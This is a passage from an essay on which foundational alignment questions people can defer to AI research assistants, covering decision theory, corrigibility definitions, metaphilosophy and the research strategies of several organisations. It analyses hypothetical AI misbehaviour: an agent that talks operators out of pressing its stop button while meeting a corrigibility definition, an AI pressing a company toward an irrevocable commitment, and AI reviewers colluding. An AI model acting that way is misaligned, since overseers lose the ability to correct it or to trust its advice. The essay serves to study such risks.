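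In the second test, the developer gives reviewers altered copies of the new proposal itself, along with some unaltered ones to measure false alarms. The first three changes below are of kinds used in *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026), the fourth follows Litvak, and the last is an empty theory.

| Change | Example |
|---|---|
| Wrong number | Taking both boxes is worth $1,000 instead of $11,000 |
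| Reversed claim | Functional decision theory takes both boxes when the million is visible |
| Overstated claim | A result about perfect predictors now covers all predictors |
| Omission | The rule for when two programs count as the same procedure is missing |
| Empty definition | Every possible choice counts as rational |

The results also give an estimate of how many real errors the reviewers missed. Suppose they catch 18 of 20 planted wrong numbers and 4 of 20 planted omissions. They also find 9 real wrong numbers and 3 real omissions. If real errors are as easy to spot as planted ones, the proposal contains about

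$$\frac{9}{0.9} + \frac{3}{0.2} = 10 + 15 = 25$$

real errors of these two kinds. The reviewers have found 12, and 12 of the 13 they missed are omissions. If they had caught none of the planted omissions, the second fraction would have a zero underneath and the developer would have no estimate. Litvak considered a similar correction and expects it to fail for this reason.

The developer can plant only errors that she knows are errors. She can't use the choice to leave the $1,000 behind when the million is visible, because decision theorists disagree about whether it is a mistake. But she can plant equally bad arguments for both answers. If reviewers who favour taking one box reject the bad arguments for taking two but accept those for taking one, she knows they are judging the conclusion rather than the argument. Their approval of the AI's proposal may then mean only that they already agreed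 with it.

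## What humans may have to settle first

Every way of judging an AI's theory depends on people having some standard of their own. For example, a developer who plants bad arguments on both sides of a dispute has to be able to recognise a bad argument. This is a problem for premise 5, that nothing people must do before the window depends on the theory. If people need part of the theory to judge the rest, they can't leave that part to an AI.

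### The recognition argument

The argument that humans must go first has three steps and a conclusion.

1. To accept an answer, you need a standard for judging it.
2. When the question is foundational, the right standard is part of what you are asking for.
3. If you take the standard from the AI that gave the answer, the AI is vouching for itself.
4. So people have to settle the standard before they ask.

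Suppose a developer asks an AI to define when it is reasonable to trust a smarter successor. It seems she could tell whether the definition is right only if she already knew when such trust is reasonable.

Plato raised the same puzzle in the *Meno* about 2,400 years ago. Meno asks how Socrates can search for virtue without knowing what it is, since he wouldn't recognise it if he found it. Socrates responds by asking an uneducated boy to double the area of a square with sides two feet long. The boy tries sides of four feet, which gives sixteen square feet instead of eight, and then three feet, which gives nine. Socrates then draws the diagonal, and the boy recognises that a square built on it has the right area, though he couldn't have found this answer alone.

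The boy knows he is looking for a square with an area of eight square feet, but Meno has no such description of virtue. When Meno suggests that virtue is the ability to rule over people, Socrates objects that a child can be virtuous too. They know enough about virtue to reject several definitions this way, but the dialogue ends without one they accept.

### Accepting an answer without a definition

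The history of probability counts against step 1. Two gamblers each stake 32 coins on a game, and the first to win three rounds takes all 64. They have to stop when one leads two rounds to one. In 1494 Luca Pacioli proposed dividing the coins in proportion to the rounds won, which gives the leader about 43. Niccolò Tartaglia objected in 1556 that this rule would give everything to the winner of the first round if a long game stopped there. Tartaglia had no correct rule of his own, and he thought the question was more for judges than for mathematicians.

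In 1654 Pierre de Fermat and Blaise Pascal solved it by different methods. Fermat counted the ways the game could have continued. Two more rounds would settle it, and the leader wins in three of the four equally likely cases. Pascal worked backwards. If the leader wins the next round he gets 64 coins, and if he loses it the players are level and he should get 32. The two methods give

$$\frac{3}{4} \times 64 = 48 \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac{64 + 32}{2} = 48$$

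Neither man had a general definition of probability, and the standard modern axioms date only from 1933. They could trust the answer because two separate lines of reasoning led to it, and the same reasoning deals sensibly with Tartaglia's case. Logical induction gained support similarly, from properties that nobody had built into it.

Agreement between methods isn't always enough. By 1936 Alonzo Church knew that two definitions of what a fixed procedure can calculate picked out the same functions, but Kurt Gödel was not convinced that either captured the idea. Alan Turing's definition convinced him. Turing started from what a clerk can do with pencil and paper, which connected the mathematics to something Gödel already understood.

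Tests are also weaker evidence if the AI knows them in advance. Suppose a wrong definition of trust has a 50% chance of passing any one test, and people have ten independent tests. The chance that it passes all ten is about one in a thousand. But if the AI searches through 10,000 wrong definitions, about ten will pass, and it could offer one of those in good faith. Ten more tests that the AI has never seen would reduce the expected number that pass to about 0.01, but people would have to devise those tests without the AI's help.

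### Partial standards and teachers

Tartaglia's example also raises an objection to step 2. He could reject Pacioli's rule without knowing the right one, because a partial standard is enough to rule out a bad answer. In the same way, a developer who can't define trust may still know that persuasiveness alone doesn't make an agent trustworthy. The difficulty comes after she has ruled out the bad definitions, when several remaining ones give the same answer in every case she has thought of but different answers about smarter successors.

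Step 3 is too strict, because people learn most of their standards from others. A student learns from her teacher what counts as a proof, then uses that standard to find mistakes in the teacher's own proofs. This isn't circular, because she can test the lessons against arithmetic she could already do. Learning standards this way failed among the Italian geometers, whose students had no exact definitions to check the lessons against. An AI teacher could make a bad standard seem obviously right, so people need some checks that don't come from the AI.

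Even if all three steps were sound, people would not have to settle the whole standard before asking AI assistants for proposals. They could develop it during the window by rejecting proposals and learning from their reasons for doing so. They need only a starting point beforehand, such as a set of cases they are sure about. The recognition argument therefore counts against strong deferral but does not rule out weak deferral.

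### Asking for probability theory before it existed

Soares and Fallenstein's example of unsafe delegation was a person who doesn't understand probability asking a machine for "good ways to revise how confident you are about claims." Someone who did this in 1600, before probability theory was developed, could still judge each method by its record, for example by checking whether claims given 30% confidence came true 30% of the time.

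Suppose it rains on 30% of days. A forecaster who announces "30%" every morning passes the king's test perfectly and is no use to any farmer. A better forecaster says 50% on half the days and 10% on the other half, and is also right about how often it rains. The king's test can't tell them apart. A later standard, the Brier score, takes the average squared gap between the forecast and what happened, counting rain as 1 and no rain as 0. The two forecasters score

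$$0.3 \times 0.7^2 + 0.7 \times 0.3^2 = 0.21 \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac{0.5 \times 0.5}{2} + \frac{0.1 \times 0.9}{2} = 0.17$$

and lower is better. This supports Soares and Fallenstein's claim that theory helps people ask the right questions.

The king could also have discovered the problem from a few bad harvests. Soares and Fallenstein acknowledge that applications have often come before theory, and they insist on theory first only where mistakes can kill people. Their example is convincing for a decision people can make only once, such as whether to hand power to a successor, but weaker for work they can repeat and correct.

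They also think a chess programmer needs both a definition of checkmate and the idea of a tree of moves. But you need only the rules to recognise a strong chess program, because you can play against it. The tree of moves explains why the program is strong. Agent foundations often lacks even an equivalent of checkmate, which would be a description of success that people can apply without understanding how the system achieved it.

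### Can prediction correct an AI's standards?

An AI needs standards too, and its designers choose, at least implicitly, which kinds of reasoning it counts as valid. In his Arbital essay on stable self-improvement, Christiano considers what happens if they leave out a valid pattern of reasoning. The first AI would treat that pattern as an error and design successors that also reject it, so the omission could become permanent. The result might be a system that reasons well about most things but can't reason about its own behaviour.

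Christiano doubts this would happen. An AI that wants to predict the world will tend to accept whatever reasoning leads to correct predictions, at least as suggestive evidence. Suppose its designers allowed it to trust only strict proofs. If another AI predicts the outputs of long computations correctly 95% of the time by extrapolating from shorter ones, the first AI has a reason to start doing the same. Christiano thinks people adopted logic and arithmetic in much the same way. Mathematicians have argued over the rules of logic and revised them, and natural selection, which does not reason, produced human brains.

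This is a good reply when wrong reasoning leads to wrong predictions, but different standards sometimes predict the same things. For example, some mathematicians reject the rule that every statement is either true or false. Ordinary arithmetic proves exactly the same claims of the form "this program finishes on every input" with or without the rule, so no run of a program could show an AI that it was wrong to reject it. Rejecting the rule would do little harm here because it doesn't change these predictions. A difference in values or decision theory can also leave every prediction unchanged, but it can change what the AI does.

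People who disagree about what to choose in Newcomb's problem still make the same predictions about the money. Epoch AI therefore reports scores on DTBench, a set of decision-theory questions by Oesterheld and colleagues, using only the 407 questions with objectively correct answers. It leaves out the 130 about what people should do.

A 2026 experiment shows that training can still change a model's answers to such questions. In *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner's dilemmas*, researchers trained Kimi K2.6, a language model from China, on games against copies of itself. Each copy gets 1 point if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 2 points and the other loses 1.

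The researchers sampled sixteen answers at a time and scored each against the other fifteen. Suppose twelve cooperate and four defect. A cooperator meets eleven cooperators and four defectors, while a defector meets twelve cooperators and three defectors. Their average scores are

$$\frac{11 \times 1 + 4 \times (-1)}{15} \approx 0.47 \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac{12 \times 2 + 3 \times 0}{15} = 1.6$$

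Training strengthens answers that beat the group's average, which is 0.75 here, so it makes defection more common. If every copy ends up defecting, they all get zero.

After this training, Kimi was 3.4 times as likely to call causal decision theory correct when asked directly. On the 130 unscored questions, 24 of its answers moved from agreeing only with evidential decision theory to agreeing only with causal decision theory, and two moved the other way.

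This doesn't show that causal decision theory is right, because the scoring assumed the causal way of comparing choices. It measured what each answer gained while holding the other copies' answers fixed. If the researchers had scored each group of sixteen by its average, they would have rewarded cooperation, since that average equals the share of cooperators. Christiano's reply requires feedback that doesn't depend on the disputed standard, and there is none here.

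For comparison, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each preferred functional decision theory in 100 out of 100 answers. All of a model's answers come from the same training, so they aren't 100 independent opinions.

### Values and the next few steps

Values raise a further problem, because there may be no correct answer for an AI to discover. Carlsmith's *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy* (2026) gives the example of whether people may use pigs in medical experiments. Two people with similar moral beliefs could extend them carefully to this case and still disagree, and it isn't clear that either has made a mistake. People may still care that an AI extends their concepts the way they would, even if they can't describe how they do it. Carlsmith therefore writes of "human-like" philosophy instead of correct philosophy.

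One method he describes is reflective equilibrium, in which people repeatedly compare general principles with their judgements about cases and revise either when they conflict. An AI that began with different judgements, or gave them different weights, could follow the method perfectly and still reach different conclusions. In this respect, step 3 of the recognition argument is more convincing for values than for mathematics, because there may be no independent truth about values for an AI teacher to pass on.

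Carlsmith thinks people don't have to solve ethics first, or even know what procedure would solve it. He thinks they need to take the next few steps well, with AI systems that follow instructions and don't seize power. Such systems can often just ask when they are unsure. Identifying the worst kinds of misbehaviour, such as killing people or escaping onto other computers, doesn't take sophisticated philosophy. People also make philosophical mistakes all the time without permanent harm.

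He makes an exception for manipulation. People will rely on AI systems to help with later philosophical questions, and most of those systems will be in a position to manipulate them. An AI whose concept of manipulation differs from theirs in an important way could change their minds by means they would reject if they understood them. They can't safely leave the question of what counts as manipulation to the AI, because a wrong answer could affect how they judge every other answer.

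### Wei Dai on metaphilosophy

Wei Dai, a computer engineer known for his work on cryptography, is more pessimistic. He thinks people understand philosophical reasoning, the study of which he calls metaphilosophy, much less well than mathematical reasoning. *Some Thoughts on Metaphilosophy* (2019) compares philosophy to a computer that may revise its output any number of times. The computer solves a problem if it eventually stops revising and its last answer is right, but someone watching could see the correct answer and never know it was final. A mathematical proof usually ends an argument, perhaps after a few rounds of finding and fixing flaws, but in philosophy there may be no number of rounds that is always enough.

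Developers could train an AI to imitate human philosophers, but Dai doubts that people could check whether the imitation was accurate. He divides philosophical thinking into proposing arguments, evaluating them, and changing how one thinks as a result. An AI might learn to evaluate arguments from examples. But it would have few examples of important new arguments to learn from, and nobody can directly observe how a thinker's mind changes. A commenter suggested building better and better models of philosophy and trusting them once they kept agreeing. Dai replied that the models might all fail on whole classes of problems that nobody had thought to test.

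In the comments on *The Argument from Philosophical Difficulty* (2019), he also says that solving metaphilosophy is itself a philosophical problem. He therefore expects human-level AI to be of little help with it if people have made little progress by the time that AI arrives. If he is right, premise 5 fails for a very large question.

The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah replied that this could mean either that metaphilosophy is too hard for AI or that AI can help only once people have started. In the first case, he said, the problem is equally hard whether or not people start early. He saw no argument for the second and said Dai needed to give one. Shah also guessed that AI might narrow the gap between technical and philosophical progress, because humans are barely capable of philosophy, which leaves AI more room to improve on them. Dai answered that companies will probably spend more on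 technical ability, because customers will pay for it, and that nobody had proposed a safe way to speed up philosophy.

Shah is right that the claim about timing doesn't follow from the difficulty of the subject. Dai's point about incentives has held up better. AI systems have helped settle several famous mathematical problems, and nobody has a comparable list for philosophy. That is partly because philosophers rarely agree that anyone has settled anything, so an AI could be making progress that goes unrecognized. Bentham's Bulldog, in *Can AI do philosophy?* (2026), gives reasons to think AI could do philosophy well even though its answers are generally unverifiable, but doesn't regard success as guaranteed. The dispute was still open in 2026, when Forethought's podcast interview with Dai, *Could AI help solve philosophy*, discussed whether people must solve metaphilosophy before trusting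 AI on the long-run future.

### Four classes of question

Under Premise 5, people can answer some foundational questions themselves and leave others to AI. It helps to sort the questions by what would go wrong if people left them to an AI.

| Class | Example | If people leave it to the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Needed to state the task | Has an agent shut down if a copy of it is still running? | The AI chooses, and its theorem is about whatever it chose |
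| Needed to recognise an answer | Which cases must any definition of reasonable trust get right? | People can't tell a good definition from one that only sounds good |
| Needed to trust the reasoner | When does persuading someone become manipulating them? | A mistake can distort the AI's help with everything else |
| Safe to leave | Does rescaling the probabilities repair the self-predicting AIXI in environments that involve chance? | A mistake wastes time, and people can correct it later |

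People can often answer a question about the task by making a choice, without any theory. For example, the people who want the diamond can decide whether carbon-14 counts as diamond. To recognise an answer, they need test cases they agree on, which are usually easier to produce than a definition.

The reasoner doesn't have to be perfect either. Redwood Research hopes for a "Basin of Good Deference", meaning that AI systems which start out aligned and wise enough would make their successors more so. In a toy model, let e be the share of hard judgements that one generation gets wrong, and let the next generation's share be

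$$e_{\text{next}} = \frac{e^2}{0.1}$$

An error rate that starts at 8% falls to 6.4%, then 4.1%, then 1.7%, while one that starts at 12% rises to 14%, then 21%, then 43%. In this model, people only have to get the error rate below 10%, and later generations reduce it further. In reality, nobody knows where the threshold is, or how to measure the error rate for judgements that people can't check. Redwood Research is fairly confident that something like this basin exists but accepts that it may be very hard to reach. It would also leave long-run decisions about values to humans.

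The same question can belong to different classes at different times. People can leave the choice between decision theories open while philosophers debate it. But if AI systems that are supposed to check one another use a decision theory to choose whether to cooperate, a developer needs to know which one before relying on them. The Kimi experiment also shows that when people leave a question open, training on something else can still push an AI towards an answer nobody chose.

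### A definition of corrigibility

Suppose an AI research assistant formally defines corrigibility, which is an agent's willingness to let people correct it or shut it down. Under its definition, an agent is corrigible if it stops at least 99.9% of the time when its operators press the stop button. The assistant also provides a theorem that a certain training method always produces such agents, and Lean accepts the proof.

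People can safely leave the proof to the AI and to Lean. To judge the definition, they need a test case, such as an agent that talks its operators out of pressing the button. Suppose the operators would have pressed it 20 times in a month if the agent had said nothing. The agent talks them out of 18 of those presses and stops the two times they do press it, so it satisfies the definition perfectly.

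The developer rejects the definition, and the AI adds a condition:

$$P(\text{press} \mid \text{agent speaks}) \;\ge\; P(\text{press} \mid \text{agent stays silent})$$

This excludes the manipulative agent, but it also excludes some honest ones. Suppose 15 of the 20 presses would have been false alarms, and an honest agent tells the operators so. They then press only five times, so the agent is incorrigible under the new definition.

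A partial standard was enough to reject both versions, without any advanced theory. To accept a third version, the developer would need to distinguish an honest explanation from manipulation. She could prepare by collecting conversations that people already agree are honest or manipulative, and hiding some of them from the AI. But the collection couldn't cover forms of persuasion that nobody has seen yet, and Carlsmith thinks a superintelligent AI would have to apply the concept of manipulation even to cases people can't understand.

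The developer also has to decide whose button presses count. If an intruder presses the button, an agent that obeys him satisfies the definition, though the developer might not want it to obey him. She can't settle this choice with a theorem, but she can make it before the AI starts work.

### A decision theory with alarming advice

Now suppose the AI argues for a new decision theory. The theory gives the accepted answer to all 407 scored questions in DTBench, and reviewers find no mistake in the calculations. Under the theory, the company should also sign an irrevocable promise to give a tenth of its computing power to certain future AI systems. According to the argument, those systems will predict whether the company keeps such promises and will help only a company that does.

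The reviewers are alarmed, and their alarm is some evidence against the theory. Suppose they had given it a 20% chance of being right, and they think a correct theory would give advice this alarming 10% of the time and a wrong one 40% of the time. By Bayes' rule the chance falls to

$$\frac{0.2 \times 0.1}{0.2 \times 0.1 + 0.8 \times 0.4} \approx 6\%$$

That is a large drop, but it isn't a refutation. People have sometimes been right to accept conclusions that at first seemed absurd, as mathematicians did with Cantor's work on infinity. In a podcast description, Forethought mentions the opposite danger, that rejecting whatever looks weird in an AI's moral reasoning could lock in something mediocre.

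The company can refuse the promise without deciding whether the theory is right. People can safely leave the theory to AI research assistants while it is only a subject for debate, but they would have to settle it before signing, because they couldn't undo a mistake. Even an honest AI could be wrong about the theory, and later observations might not reveal the error.

If the theory is right, the company might lose the help of those future systems by refusing. The AI might stress this risk and warn that there is no time to check the theory. That warning is a reason for more suspicion, because an AI trying to manipulate the company could give it even if the theory were wrong.

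The company can also test how much evidence the AI's confidence provides. It could retrain copies on the twin game, scoring some on single answers and others on whole groups, and then show them all the argument. If the copies' verdicts depend on how they were retrained, the AI's endorsement adds little to the argument itself. If they agree anyway, the endorsement is stronger evidence, though they might still share a mistake from before the retraining.

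## How to divide the theoretical work between now and later

Strong deferral fails because people have to decide some questions before the window opens, such as whose presses of a stop button count. Researchers who accept weak deferral still disagree about what a theorist should work on this year.

### Humans first

MIRI's original policy was that people should work out for themselves the theory they thought unsafe to delegate. Wentworth gives a good argument for this in *Beliefs and disagreements about automating alignment* (2022), a summary of interviews with researchers. People can partly see how they reached their own ideas, so they can check whether that way of thinking is reliable. Their progress also leaves less for an AI to search for. Wentworth measures the search in bits, where raising the chance of solving the problem from p to certainty takes log₂(1/p) bits. For starting chances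 of a half and one in a million, that is

$$\log_2 \frac{1}{0.5} = 1 \qquad \text{and} \qquad \log_2 \frac{1}{0.000001} \approx 20$$

He thinks a 20-bit search is much more dangerous, because a method that works under light pressure can fail subtly under heavy pressure.

Wentworth and Christiano debated this in the comments on Leike's post *A minimal viable product for alignment* (2022). Wentworth argued that, of all possible ten-page proposals a human reviewer would approve, only a tiny fraction would be correct, because correctness is a further complicated condition. Christiano replied that the same argument applies to proposals written by people, and that what matters is how well reviewers can judge them. Wentworth answered that human authors can explain their thinking to people who think in similar ways, but an AI's thinking may be so different that it could more easily invent a convincing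 explanation than follow one.

The policy's main weakness is that people may be too slow. MIRI (2024) reached this conclusion in a strategy update by its chief executive, Malo Bourgon. It had focused on agent foundations from 2013 and turned in 2017 to a more engineering-heavy programme, which Soares said in 2020 had "largely failed". By January 2024 MIRI thought it very unlikely that the alignment field would progress fast enough to prevent human extinction. It prioritised policy and public communication and began seeking an international agreement to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI. It kept its agent foundations team but did not try to expand it. In December 2024 MIRI called a catastrophe extremely likely unless governments suspended frontier AI research.

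Soares and Yudkowsky now also favour a kind of deferral. According to a footnote in the January update, both think people should not attempt technical alignment at their present level of intelligence. They would rather enhance human intelligence first, for example by running human minds on computers, and then leave alignment to the smarter people. Carlsmith also supports careful work on enhancement, but he worries it would require a very long pause in AI development.

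A commenter on the update thought MIRI had given up on theory too early. The commenter estimated that only 10 to 20 people had tried an original approach to alignment, and that many of them shared the same background assumptions. Physicists searched for the aether for decades because they assumed absolute rest, and then Einstein transformed the field within a year. The commenter thought researchers might solve alignment, or at least become much less confused, within ten years. This is a fair objection to treating slow progress as proof of failure, but most of the takeoff forecasts leave less than ten years. MIRI also made its judgement before AI systems could prove major theorems. These systems now remove much of the delay in proving results, but less of the delay in finding definitions.

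### Experiments first

Carlsmith would have developers first automate the research that AI systems do best and people judge best, which is work that can be checked by experiment or formal proof. Developers would then use that automated research to improve the methods for judging everything else, such as debate, tests of whether a skill carries over, and tools for detecting scheming. Once those methods had improved, they would automate conceptual research.

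For example, AI agents could run thousands of trials in which reviewers judge an argument with a planted flaw, to find out which kinds of help make reviewers better at spotting it. People have never had enough labour to do this properly. Anthropic has already tried something similar. Before the study in which agents trained faults out of models, it had Claude look for good ways to use weak models to teach stronger ones, according to Anthropic's *Automated researchers can reliably mitigate alignment failures* (2026). People need to know how a weak teacher can train a strong student if they are going to supervise systems smarter than themselves.

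Carlsmith's plan is also useful if it fails, because automated experiments could produce evidence of danger that persuades governments or companies to slow down.

The plan depends on conceptual choices from the start, because someone has to decide what the experiments should measure. Cotton-Barratt points out that people might be better at designing training that produces aligned systems than at measuring alignment. In that case, agents that optimised the best available measure would do worse than developers who followed their best guess about training. A commenter on Carlsmith's essay adds that companies can ultimately judge capabilities research by revenue, or by how many chips and how much electricity the economy produces, while people have to judge alignment by their own fallible opinions. Capabilities research might therefore be easier to automate, no matter how much effort goes into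 alignment.

Foundational theory would also get whatever time was left. If a company had a nine-month lead and spent six months improving its methods of judgement, it would have three months for the conceptual work.

### Theory now, with AI help

Resolution, which formalized Hironaka's theorem, is the largest attempt to do alignment theory now with AI assistants. Its founders come from the UK AI Security Institute's alignment team and from Timaeus, a group that applies singular learning theory to alignment. In 2026 Resolution announced a $160 million grant from Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy. Of this, $108 million is guaranteed, and the other $52 million depends on hiring and on how much computing power the work needs. Resolution aims to have 40 to 80 full-time staff within two years.

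Resolution expects theory to help people decide which AI-generated research to keep. Its founders write that "a proof is worth a thousand experiments". A proof at least establishes that its conclusion follows from its assumptions, whereas a benchmark score can rise for the wrong reasons. The founders want to use both theory and experiments to screen out false progress.

Suppose AI agents produce 1,000 results, of which 100 are real progress. If 90% of the good results and 20% of the bad ones pass a check by proof, 90 good and 180 bad results remain, so a third are good. If those results are then tested by an equally accurate experiment whose mistakes are independent of the first check's, 81 good and 36 bad remain, and the good share rises to 69%. But if the 180 bad results depend on a wrong definition that the experiment also uses, they may all pass, and the good share would be 31%, slightly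 lower than before the experiment.

Definitions are therefore the policy's weak point. Resolution acknowledges that choosing good ones may be the hardest part of mathematics, and that AI systems do not yet have the research judgement of the best people. It plans to gather experienced researchers, have them exercise that judgement many times, and train models on the resulting data. Even so, its founders are not confident that automation will work in time. Two of them, Geoffrey Irving and Jacob Pfau, also worked on the paper in which Bowkis and colleagues warn about misleading safety assessments.

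Resolution draws on several theories, hoping that partial success in one area can fill a gap in another. For example, learning theory might show whether training ever reaches the safe outcomes that game theory predicts for debate. Its founders argue that researchers need to exchange ideas like these often, because groups that share ideas every six months get only six exchanges in three years, while people who meet weekly get about 150. Alignment has few experienced researchers, though, and Resolution admits that it may hire people whom other new groups need.

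### Preparing for automation

Cotton-Barratt thinks people should spend less effort on automating experiments, because companies will do that anyway. It takes largely the same skills as making AI more capable. He would instead prepare to automate conceptual research by collecting training data, building benchmarks, and writing software that gets better research out of existing models. He would also give automated experimenters better goals.

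The best argument for this is that success would be very valuable. Cotton-Barratt thinks that automating conceptual alignment research well would nearly finish the job, since the AI could then work out how to automate the rest and how far to trust the results. He expects automated experiments mainly to prevent a catastrophe long enough for this to happen.

There is plenty of training data to prepare. A commenter on *Beliefs and disagreements about automating alignment* estimated in 2022 that all written alignment research came to about 100 million tokens, or fragments of words. Minerva, a model for solving mathematical problems, was trained on about 5 billion tokens of worked solutions, fifty times as much. Only a small part of the alignment writing contained clear and correct solutions. The 951 critiques that Cooper and colleagues rated are an example of better data, but the dataset is very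 small.

One of the researchers interviewed for the summary warned against automating a step before understanding it. Someone could build a machine that imitates a person who touches an object and reports how hot it feels. A thermometer is far more useful because it is based on the discovery that a single number predicts which of two touching objects will warm up. Similarly, a model that imitates alignment papers would be less useful than one built on an understanding of what makes a definition good.

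The policy is also weakest here. To build a benchmark for conceptual work, researchers have to agree on which work is good, and an AI trained on a mistaken benchmark will learn its mistakes. Cotton-Barratt adds that better automated conceptual research could contribute to dangerous technologies as well as safety, though he thinks it is probably worth pursuing.

In *Why I support prosaic alignment*, Halberstadt (2026) proposes a version with less theory. He doubts that today's practical training methods will work on a superintelligence, but he thinks they might keep working for a couple more generations of models. People could then ask one of those models to solve alignment, and check its answer. He cites the Riemann proof as evidence that AI systems trained with today's methods can solve theoretical problems without doing too much harm. He thinks theorists should now break alignment down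 into mathematical questions for later models, though he allows that the models may become good at this too. The Riemann proof is weak evidence that models can formulate such questions, because the hypothesis had already been stated exactly for 167 years. Africa thinks models can suggest formalizations but can't yet judge whether one captures the right concern, and he thinks this is unlikely to change within 18 months. He recommends funding researchers with good judgement instead of people to carry out their ideas.

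### What early work is worth

These policies all assume that some work is better done early. In *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014), the philosopher Toby Ord gives the main reason to wait, which he calls nearsightedness. People who work on a distant danger may choose the wrong problem, duplicate what others would have done anyway, or struggle with something that later tools make easy. He thought it plausible that specific research done early was worth less than a tenth of the same research done later. But early work that corrects the field's direction or increases the labour available later could be worth ten times as much.

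AI research assistants are the kind of later tool Ord had in mind, so his argument supports deferring most proofs. It doesn't support deferring the problem statement, because a good one sets the direction for all the AI labour that follows. Nearsightedness is also less of a problem than it was when Ord wrote in 2014. A survey of experts at the time gave 2040 as the median date for an even chance of human-level AI, whereas theorists in 2026 can already experiment with predecessors of the systems that would do the work.

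Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, gives a reason not to wait. If nobody knows how hard a problem is, each doubling of effort might add about the same amount to the chance of solving it. One more unit of work is then worth about 1/r, where r is the total work that people will do before they need the answer. Let S mean that AI comes soon and L that it comes later. He compares the value v of extra work on the two cases as

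$$\frac{v(S)}{v(L)} = \frac{p(S)}{p(L)} \times \frac{n(S)}{n(L)} \times \frac{r(L)}{r(S)}$$

where p is the probability of each case and n measures how relevant today's work would be to it. The median estimates from a few colleagues were 0.22, 1.5 and 10, which makes work for the early case about 3.3 times as valuable. A second model, in which early work attracts more work later, reversed the result and made work for the later case about one and a half times as valuable. The estimates varied so much that one person's numbers could change the answer.

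The same reasoning applies to a short window and a long one. Suppose there is a 20% chance that the window is short and produces only 200 researcher-years of theory, and an 80% chance that it is long and produces 20,000. The value of an extra researcher-year now is then proportional to

$$\frac{0.2}{200} = 0.001 \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac{0.8}{20{,}000} = 0.00004$$

in the two cases. Work done now has 25 times as much of its value in the short window, even though a short window is less likely. A theorist should therefore choose work that would be useful if AI systems had only a few months to build on it.

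Christiano gives further reasons to do theoretical work now in his comment on *A minimal viable product for alignment*, even though he thinks AI help may make his own work irrelevant in the long term. AI systems may be worse at some parts of alignment than others, so people might remain the bottleneck on those parts. People who do the research also learn how to delegate it, because they find out which steps they can describe exactly and which depend on judgement they can't yet explain.

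Early work also shortens serial chains. In the earlier worked example, doing the year of human judgement before the window would cut the work left for the window from 1.9 years to 0.9. Ord was less sure of this reason than of his others, because the examples he knew from business involved delays of a couple of years at most. A delay of that length matters much more here, because the whole window might last only two years.

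Finally, researchers might discover that the problem has no solution. Christiano thinks learning this early would give people time to avoid dangerous kinds of AI. Such a discovery would also strengthen MIRI's case for a halt, and Resolution stayed independent of the AI companies partly so it could publicise one. But an impossibility proof may rule out only one approach. Christiano's argument about successors, for example, avoids the Löbian obstacle.

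### Four problems

For each problem, the choice between these policies depends mostly on whether people can check an answer and whether they need one before they rely on AI systems for most of the research.

| Problem | Can people check an answer? | Do they need it early? |
|---|---|---|
| Does a standard rescaling repair the self-predicting AIXI in environments that involve chance? | Yes, by proof | No |
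| When will AI systems that review one another's work collude? | Mostly, by proof for simple programs and by experiment for real models | Yes, before AI systems become the main reviewers |
| Should an agent take one box or two in Newcomb's problem? | No, only the calculations | No, unless an AI will act on the answer in a way nobody can undo |
| When is it reasonable to trust a smarter successor? | Only against cases that people already agree on | Yes, before handing over control |

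The policies hardly differ on AIXI. MIRI's original policy would make it a low priority for human researchers, because better prediction helps AI in general. The other three would let an AI attempt the proof, which a researcher could have one do today.

Resolution's approach suits collusion best, and Resolution lists the mathematics of programs that read each other's code among its interests. Its researchers could have AI systems prove when simple programs collude, then test whether real models collude under similar conditions. Someone following Carlsmith would start with the tests, for example by planting errors in one copy's work and counting how often other copies report them. Cotton-Barratt's policy would turn those tests into a benchmark. Human theorists could also prove the theorems alone, but would have little reason to refuse AI help.

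MIRI's theorists developed their own decision theory for Newcomb's problem. Carlsmith would let people wait for better ways to judge such arguments, while Cotton-Barratt's approach would favour collecting more rated arguments like those of Cooper and colleagues. Resolution could use AI to explore what each theory implies without choosing one. Waiting seems right here, provided developers check that training on other tasks isn't determining which theory their models follow, as it did with Kimi.

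The policies differ most on trusting a successor. Under MIRI's original policy, people would look for a definition of that trust themselves, as they have for more than a decade. Carlsmith's policy is to start by testing how well AI systems judge slightly more capable ones. Under Resolution's policy, AI systems would propose definitions and prove what follows from them, and experienced people would decide which definitions to keep. Cotton-Barratt's policy is to prepare cases for judging the proposed definitions.

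Preparing the cases is the best place to start, because it takes little work and the other policies need them too. A small group could spend a few months describing successors that people clearly should or shouldn't trust, and keep half of the descriptions secret. AI systems could then propose definitions of a trustworthy successor while researchers tested them on the secret half and on real models. If every definition failed, the developer would know before the handover that she had no good grounds for going ahead.
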